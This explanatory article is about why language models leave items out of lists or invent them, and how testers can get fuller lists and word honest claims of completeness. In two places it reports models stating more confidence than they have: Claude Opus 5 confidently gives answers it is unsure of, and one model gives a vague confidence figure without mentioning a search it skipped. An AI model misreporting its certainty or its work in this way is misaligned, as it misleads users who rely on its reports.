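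The scoring of more general tests has also begun to change. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave AA-Omniscience a 15% weight in its main index of model intelligence (10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating). Kalai and colleagues had asked for such changes, arguing that separate hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known rankings still rewarded guessing.

### Why validity and completeness can conflict

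Some theoretical results seem to show that a model can't both avoid false items and cover a whole set. They build on a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan described in 2024. An adversary secretly picks one set from a known collection and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, a learner must name a new member. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of rounds, it names no more false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed with any countable collection of infinite sets, but their method names members from an ever smaller part of the set.

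*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives an example in which a secret set contains either all whole numbers or all those from some starting point upward. A learner that has seen 12, 5 and 9 can safely answer 13, because every possible set that contains 12 also contains 13. It can keep giving higher numbers forever without an error.

Covering the whole set is much harder, because the learner doesn't know whether 4 belongs. If it assumes the set starts at 5, it may leave out infinitely many numbers. It can correct itself whenever a lower number appears, but if the set contains all whole numbers, it will have to keep doing so forever. If it instead assumes the set contains all whole numbers, it may include infinitely many false ones, and no later example can reveal the mistake.

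Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can eventually produce the entire set without false items only for collections where it could also identify the set the adversary picked. Most interesting collections fail this condition. Allowing the learner to miss a finite number of members helps only a little. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) similarly show that for some collections, no method can list every remaining member once the learner stops receiving examples.

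The results depend on several conditions:

- Every set in the collection is infinite.
- The learner sees only members of the set, and nobody tells it what doesn't belong.
- The method must work for every set in the collection and for every order in which the adversary might reveal the members.
- The learner may make any finite number of mistakes before it settles down.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first condition is that the set be infinite, which rules out a list of twenty novels. They require this because a learner would eventually run out of new members of a finite set. Their theory therefore doesn't cover a model that has run out of answers.

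If every possible set is finite, a learner can simply list the members it has seen so far, and its list will eventually be both valid and complete. For a set of twenty novels, the list is complete once the twentieth has appeared, and it stays complete. But unless the learner knows the total, it can't tell that it has finished, because a twenty-first might still appear. This result is more relevant to judging a completeness claim than the impossibility theorems are.

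The theorems therefore don't show that a model must omit some of Zola's novels or invent others. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. On finite lists, the conflict between leaving out correct titles and adding false ones comes from uncertainty. A model that adds only titles it is at least 90% sure of will list fewer false ones than a model that accepts anything above 50%, but it will also leave out more correct ones.

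### Signals of false items and of exhausted memory

A warning sign can mean that an item is false, that the model has run out of correct ones, or both. The difference mattered in GPT-4's list of capitals, which contained many false items while correct ones were still missing. The table shows how well each sign distinguishes the two.

| Sign | Is the item false? | Has the model run out? |
|---|---|---|
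| It comes late in the list | More likely than for early items | Depends on how many items the model knows |
| It repeats an earlier item | Not necessarily, but false items often come just before | Often, though the sign comes late |
| It appears in few of the model's other lists | More likely, but obscure correct items also appear rarely | Unclear without checking the items |
| The model doesn't recognise its name internally | Likely if the name is invented, but misplaced real items pass | No evidence |

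Ivgi and colleagues directly tested how models' answers change over the course of a list. They used 95 questions with at most fifteen correct answers each, but prompted the models for 25. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The models, from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, usually gave correct answers first, then false ones, and finally repeated themselves. This order was far from random for every combination of model and dataset tested.

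The models produced false items even when the prompt didn't specify a number of answers. The original prompt required 25, so the models had to produce something after the last correct answer. From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while the number of false ones rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

In this experiment, a late position in the list was a sign both that an item was false and that the model had run out of answers it could recall, because the researchers had chosen questions with few answers. On an ordinary list, the fifteenth item could be the last member of a small set or an early member of a large one. This also makes it hard to interpret the share of GPT-4's late answers that were bad. A tester would need to know roughly how many items the model can recall before treating the fifteenth as late.

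Repetition is a more specific sign, but it tends to come after the false items. When a list of foods repeats "Cantaloupes", the items just before the repeat are worth checking. Repetition may also be a less useful warning with better models, because larger models, models with more pretraining and instruction-tuned models tended to repeat less and invent more. Making the output more random had the same effect on Pythia-12B and reduced the number of correct items.

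**Agreement across samples.** A tester can ask the same question in several new conversations and count how many of the lists contain each item. An item the model has learned should appear in more of the lists than one it made up, because made-up answers can vary. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave a different wrong birthday for Kalai each time it was asked. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers also detect hallucinations by looking for inconsistent answers to related questions. A tester could ask in separate conversations when each title on a list was published. If the model invented the title, it will probably give several different years.

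This method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the model has learned to associate *Thérèse Raquin* with the cycle, the title could appear in every list, with the correct year of publication. The method can also reject correct items that the model recalls only occasionally.

Low agreement is an even weaker sign that the model has run out. Suppose a model knows 200 animals unique to Australia and lists a random 20 each time. Two of its lists would share only two animals on average, even though every item was correct and the model had 180 more to list. A model that knows five animals and invents fifteen could also produce lists with little in common. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to check the items that differ. If most are correct, the model probably knows more, and if most are false, it has probably run out.

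**Known-entity features.** A model's internal activity can also show whether it recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Javier Ferrando and colleagues, 2025) examined models including Google's Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate features. Some features were active when the model read the name of a person, film, song or city that it knew facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Activating the known-name features made the model invent facts about unfamiliar people, while activating the unknown-name features made it decline questions about familiar ones.

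Later in 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model may therefore give a false answer when the name is familiar but it hasn't learned the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he hadn't written.

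This suggests one way that running out of answers could lead to false ones. When a model is asked to list Zola's novels, Zola's name is as familiar after the fourteenth title as before the first. If recognising the name suppresses the model's tendency to decline, nothing in this mechanism would restore that tendency when the model had no more titles to give. This is only a hypothesis, because both studies used questions about single facts.

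A tester could instead look at the activity for each listed item. An invented title should look unfamiliar, but real items that don't belong on their lists, such as the novel *Thérèse Raquin* or the capital Cairo, would probably count as known. The classifier trained by Gekhman and colleagues suits this purpose better because it judged answers rather than names. Someone using a commercial model through a chat window can't use any of these methods.

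### Telling a model not to fill gaps

In Mohammadi's pilot study, instructing models to use only the provided documents, and to say when those didn't cover part of a question, almost eliminated unsupported answers. The study used 30 cases on UK immigration, international education and software. In one, an applicant asks whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score a course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, but the documents don't cover all three. Each model answered every case five times, with and without the instruction.

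The table shows how often the models made a claim about a part the documents didn't cover. A language model judged the answers, and Mohammadi repeated the scoring with a stronger one.

| Model | Judge | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% |
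| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 9% |

The effect is large with either judge, though there were few cases. But an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Without the instruction, nobody had told the models to ignore what they had learned in training, and a claim based on that counted against them even if it was true.

With the instruction, however, Llama withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the documents did cover. Both models sometimes overstated what was in the documents. For example, one model wrote that all programmes required a certain score, when the text was "most programmes". The stronger judge found unsupported additions of this sort in 17% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's.

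In this pilot, the models could reread the documents to see where the information ended, which they can't do with a closed-book list question. Ivgi and colleagues tried a similar instruction without documents, telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they couldn't recall more. Nearly all the models produced more false items than they did without the instruction.

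Newer models may follow such an instruction better than those older ones did. But AA-Omniscience also instructs models to answer from memory only if they are confident, and hallucination rates among late-2026 models still range from 4% to well over 50%.

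## Getting fuller lists and an estimate of what is missing

Telling a model not to guess can at best keep false titles off a list. Someone who needs a complete list also has to find the missing titles. They can divide the question into parts, ask several times and merge the answers, check each item, consult a second model, and search documents or the web. Each step requires more questions or money, and none proves that the list is complete.

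### Divide the question into parts

A model asked to list the novels in Zola's Rougon-Macquart cycle has to judge when the list is complete. A program can remove the need for that judgment by sending a separate question for each year from 1871 to 1893, such as "Which novel in the cycle did Zola publish in 1871?", and stopping after the 23rd. Three of those years have no novel, so the question should allow "none" as an answer, or the model may give a false title.

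The parts have to cover the whole set, because a gap between them causes omissions that nobody will notice. Overlaps only produce some duplicates. Years and countries work well because one can check that none is missing. For the multilingual capitals, GPT-4 skipped some countries, but a program could ask about each of the 193 UN members in turn.

Dividing the question can also make recall harder. A model may give 1887 as the date of *La Terre* when given the title, but fail to name the book when given only the year. Asking again by subject (mining, the railways, the stock exchange) might produce titles that asking by year missed.

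*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) tested a method of this kind called EVE. It works from a supplied document that is assumed to contain every answer, so the results don't carry over directly to lists from memory. The models were given 100 patents for engineered systems and had to find every way each system's sensors, controllers and actuators (the parts that act on the physical world) could cause an accident. When asked to describe all the dangers, four models gave about four per patent on average. A program that combined every component with every type of unsafe action produced an average of 111. The paper doesn't report how many of the 111 are real dangers, so the comparison shows how many combinations the models left unconsidered rather than how many hazards they missed.

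### Ask several times, merge the answers and check each item

To find the components it will later combine, EVE asks the model for the full list up to four times, each time with a different prompt. It might ask for the sensors directly in one prompt and tell the model to trace each control loop in another. EVE merges the answers, then asks the model up to four separate questions about each candidate and keeps the candidates that get at least half the votes.

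| Requests for the list | Checks per candidate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.6% | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 0 | 87.8% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| 3 | 0 | 90.7% | 22.5% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 92.1% | 16.9% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 73.6% | 66.7% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 79.5% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 76.8% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.4% | 73.8% | 73.5% |

The second request raised recall by 22 points, and the third and fourth together raised it by only four. If the requests missed components independently, four of them would have found 98.6% of the components (1 − 0.344⁴). They found 92.1%, so the requests probably miss some of the same components. A fifth request would be unlikely to help much.

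Merging also brought in many wrong or duplicate entries. After four requests, only about one candidate in six counted as correct. Chen and Fleming attribute most of this to aliases, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same device. When they asked a model whether two names meant the same thing, the answer was usually no. The answers were better when they asked whether the two names referred to the same component in that particular document.

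Checking the candidates raised precision to 73.8% but lost about an eighth of the correct components that the four requests had found. The paper describes wrong verdicts as very rare, which is hard to reconcile with this loss unless the merging step combined different components. Someone who cares most about completeness should therefore keep rejected items for human review instead of deleting them.

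Overall, EVE had higher recall (81.4% against 65.6%) and precision (73.8% against 57.3%) than a single request. Self-checking worked much less well when models recalled synonyms from memory, probably because those models had no text to reread.

The number of questions rises quickly. For a patent with ten sensors, four requests would produce roughly 54 candidates, and checking each one four times would take 218 more questions. With two requests, there would be about 27 candidates and recall would be only four points lower, so two are enough for most purposes.

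### Ask a second model

A second model helps if it finds items the first one missed. LLaMA-2, for example, added Malabo to GPT-4's list of capitals. In the EVE experiment, each of the four models reached about 92% recall after four requests. The paper doesn't report their combined recall, so they may all have missed the same components.

Two lists also allow a rough estimate of what both are missing, using the capture–recapture method that biologists use to count fish in a lake:

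estimated total = (correct items in list A × correct items in list B) / items in both

Suppose one model gives 14 correct titles from Zola's cycle of 20 novels and another gives 12, with 10 in common. The merged list has 16 titles, and the estimated total is 14 × 12 / 10 = 16.8. This suggests that about one title is missing, when four actually are.

The formula assumes that a title's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. But most models list *Germinal*, and they all tend to miss the same obscure titles, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. It also requires removing the false titles first.

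### Use sources, and decide when to stop searching

A good source usually helps more than further questioning, as the Wikipedia pages did on *ListQA*. Anyone who already has one should start with it and skip the earlier steps.

Without one, the model has to search. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides what to do next. It no longer depends on its memory, but it still has to decide when to stop, because web search results never show that nothing else exists.

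*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 900 questions, most of which need several searches. In one, the agent must list all the countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. Some questions have a single answer.

Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent did best, with an average F1 of 81.9%. Its answer matched the key exactly on 66.1% of questions and contained nothing correct on 10.0%. On another 10.3% it gave everything in the key plus something false, and on the remaining 13.7% it found only some of the answers.

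The test scores only the final answer, so it can't show whether an agent judged its search complete. A few examples are suggestive, though. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that it judged to contain all the data it needed, couldn't open it, and stopped. The Gemini agent met the same obstacle, kept searching elsewhere and got part of the answer. In the paper's example of a "stopping criterion failure", GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but didn't remove those who had held a certain post. That looks more like a failure to apply the question's conditions than a failure to stop.

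Sampling also raised the share of fully correct answers here, from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two and 85.7% with eight. But if a question counted as correct whenever any of the eight lists matched the key, a user without the key would still have to work out which list was right.

### Scores on newer search tests

Newer models do much better. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives DeepSearchQA scores of 94.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 94.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. These are probably average F1 scores, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses for this test. If so, the share of lists that were exactly right is lower than these scores.

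OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a set of runs by a company that sells access to many models, counts a list as correct only if it is exact. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 77.0% of its lists correct, using up to 25 rounds of searching at $3.32 per question. The models could read only excerpts from the search results, not whole pages, so they would probably do better in ordinary use. The next table gives the share of complete lists and the cost per question for three models that used the same search provider, Perplexity.

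| Model | Up to 1 round | Up to 5 rounds | Up to 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9%, $0.09 | 64.7%, $0.44 | 76.5%, $1.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.1%, $0.12 | 59.8%, $0.25 | 73.6%, $0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.0%, $0.01 | 60.0%, $0.03 | 73.0%, $0.10 |

More searching produced more complete lists. The small gap between the models in the last column matters as much to a user, because Luna costs about a seventeenth of what Opus does. But Luna answered only 100 questions at that setting, so its true rate could easily be eight or nine percentage points higher or lower.

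Larger answers are harder to complete. *WideSearch* (2025) tests models on compiling whole tables, such as every launch of a family of rockets with dates and outcomes. In OpenRouter's 2026 runs of *WideSearch*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score for individual entries, an F1 of 84.0%, but only 21 of its 100 tables were fully correct. The other 79 weren't necessarily missing rows, because one wrong entry is enough to fail a table.

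Agents also struggle with fixed collections of documents. *MExAS* (November 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Codex agents often failed to find everything, and Claude Code could be much less efficient than a simple program that searched exhaustively. Recall fell as the collection grew. For a small collection, it may be best to have a program run the question on each document in turn and stop after the last one.

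*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) avoids the need for a full answer key by planting items in the material and checking whether the agent finds them. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate levelled off at 22.1% when there were 16 or more planted items to find. This figure is a measurement of one model in one set-up, although the paper calls it a theoretical ceiling on the model's ability.

Suppose a user knows ten members of the set from another source, doesn't mention them to the model, and then finds all ten on its list. If they are a random sample of the set, the list is at least 74% complete with 95% confidence, because a less complete list would include all ten less than 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing 95% completeness the same way would take 59 members, all on the list. Ten famous members would be much weaker evidence, because a model is least likely to miss those.

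### Asking an agent how much it has found

In *SeekerGym*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents find and how well they can estimate that amount. Each task was based on one of 120 Wikipedia articles or 80 surveys of machine-learning research. The agent saw only the article's topic and summary, and had 100 queries to retrieve all its passages. Wikipedia articles had 46 passages on average, and surveys had 103. The article served as a complete answer key, though it may not cover everything about its topic.

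The best agents retrieved 42.5% of the passages on Wikipedia (GPT-oss-20b) and 29.2% on the surveys (Gemini-2.0-Flash). These figures are low partly because the search tool was strict and returned a passage only if it was similar enough to the query. For a query about the acceleration time and weight of a Maserati MC12, the most relevant passage scored 0.697 for similarity, only just above the cut-off of 0.65.

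The way the prompt recorded the agent's earlier work made a large difference. GPT-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when its prompt contained the full history of queries and results, and 42.5% when it contained each retrieved passage once. To extend a list, it is probably better to give the model the merged list in a new conversation than to continue a long one.

Another version showed the agent the article's outline, with a marker at every missing passage. This raised Qwen3-235B's result from 41.0% to 57.6%, which is further evidence that dividing a question into parts helps. But real users don't have such an outline, and even with it the agent missed about two-fifths of the passages.

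Kim and colleagues tested self-assessment by giving each model randomly selected passages from an article and asking what fraction of the article it had been given. In the table, 90% of a model's estimates were off by no more than the margin. R² is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always giving the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Model | Margin, Wikipedia | Margin, surveys | R², Wikipedia | Typical error |
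|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 | Fairly close throughout |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.08 | Fairly close throughout |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.13 | Rarely reported near-completeness, even near the end |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.56 | 0.56 | −0.53 | Too high around the middle |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.57 | 0.56 | −0.38 | Too high when it had very little |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.74 | 0.72 | −1.55 | Often reported near-completeness when it had little |

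All six models overestimated when they had almost nothing. Otherwise, their errors went in different directions, so no single correction would work for all of them. An agent built on Gemini-2.0-Flash would tend to stop far too early, and one built on GPT-4o-mini might never stop.

A program that always answered "half" would have had a margin of about 0.45, because the true fractions were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Only GPT-oss-120b clearly beat that. The models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well do better, but the large search tests don't require models to give such an estimate.

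### Turning an estimate into a stopping rule

A poor estimate can still be useful if one knows how wrong it tends to be. Conformal calibration measures this on cases with known answers:

1. Collect n partial lists of the same kind as the one you need, for which you have complete answer keys. Work out the true completeness, c, of each.
2. Ask the model to estimate the completeness of each list. Call its estimate ĉ.
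3. Calculate the size of each error, |c − ĉ|.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. This is the margin, q.
5. On a new list, let the agent stop only when ĉ − q is at least the target.

With 19 lists, for example, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest error. Suppose q is 0.20 and the target is 0.80. If the agent estimates that its new list is 0.85 complete, it must continue, because 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65, which is below the target. It could stop only if it estimated 1.00.

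The margins in *SeekerGym* are much larger than that. Even if GPT-oss-120b estimated 1.00, subtracting its margin of 0.38 would leave 0.62, so none of the six models could meet a target of 0.80. The agent would search until its budget ran out. Kim and colleagues conclude that calibration gives usable stopping signals, but with these models the signals are usable only for very modest targets.

A tester could probably reduce the margin by counting only overestimates, since an agent that underestimates its progress doesn't stop too early. Step 3 would then use ĉ − c instead of its absolute value. This should help most with a cautious model.

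### What the guarantee covers

If the new list comes from the same source as the calibration lists, its true completeness will be within q of the estimate at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the estimates are, even for the program that always answers "half", because worse estimates produce a larger q.

The 90% is an average over all possible sets of calibration lists. With only 19 lists, about one set in twenty will give a margin that covers fewer than 77% of new cases. With the roughly 300 cases that Kim and colleagues used for Wikipedia, coverage would rarely fall more than three percentage points below 90%.

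A more serious problem is that the guarantee applies to all lists taken together, so the margin can fail more often on the lists where the agent stops. Suppose an agent estimates the completeness of 100 lists and the margin fails on ten of them. If the agent stops on 20 lists, and all ten failures are overestimates among those 20, half of its stops could be premature. This is a realistic worry because the agent stops when its estimate is high. An agent that checks after every round of searching also has many chances to stop by mistake.

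The guarantee also fails if the new list differs from the calibration lists. A margin measured on novelists may not hold for deep-sea fish, or for the same novelists if the model or prompt changes. Even within *SeekerGym*, the calibration cases were random selections of passages, whereas a real agent finds the easy passages first. The team acknowledges this difference and didn't test the stopping rule during a live search.

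This is a lot of work for someone who needs a single list, because they must first find at least nine similar lists with complete keys to get a 90% margin. It makes more sense for an organisation that needs thousands of lists of the same kind.

### Wording a truthful completeness statement

In one of OpenRouter's runs, the question was which universities appeared in three QS rankings for 2021. The right answer has five names. The model gave Harvard and Yale as the ones it could verify and added "Confidence: 55%". A reader can't tell whether 55% is the chance that the two names are right or that there are no others. The model had never searched separately for the ranking of US universities. Reporting this would have been more useful than the percentage, because the reader would have known where to look next.

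A model's stated confidence may not reflect its actual uncertainty, either. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A statement about whether a list is complete is easier to trust if it describes what the model or its user did to look for more items. The table gives examples, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| Statement | Evidence it requires |
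|---|---|
| "I recalled these 12 titles in one attempt and have not looked for more." | None beyond the list |
| "Ten more attempts with the same prompt gave no new correct titles." | Answers from ten separate conversations, with every new title checked |
| "The cycle has 20 novels and this list has 14, so six are missing." | A reliable total, and a check that all 14 belong and none appears twice |
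| "This list is probably at least 65% complete." | A margin from similar lists with complete keys, given with its confidence level and the number of lists |
| "This list has every title in the publisher's 2026 catalogue." | A comparison with the catalogue, item by item |
| "These are all there are." | A clear definition of the set, and either an authoritative list that is meant to be complete or a check of every possible candidate |

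The second statement is weaker than it sounds, because after ten attempts that produce no new title, the chance that the next attempt produces one could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

The table omits "These are all I know" because a single answer doesn't provide enough evidence for that claim. Someone would first have to question the model further and decide what counts as knowing. Until then, the strongest accurate statement is that the model has no more titles to offer at the moment.
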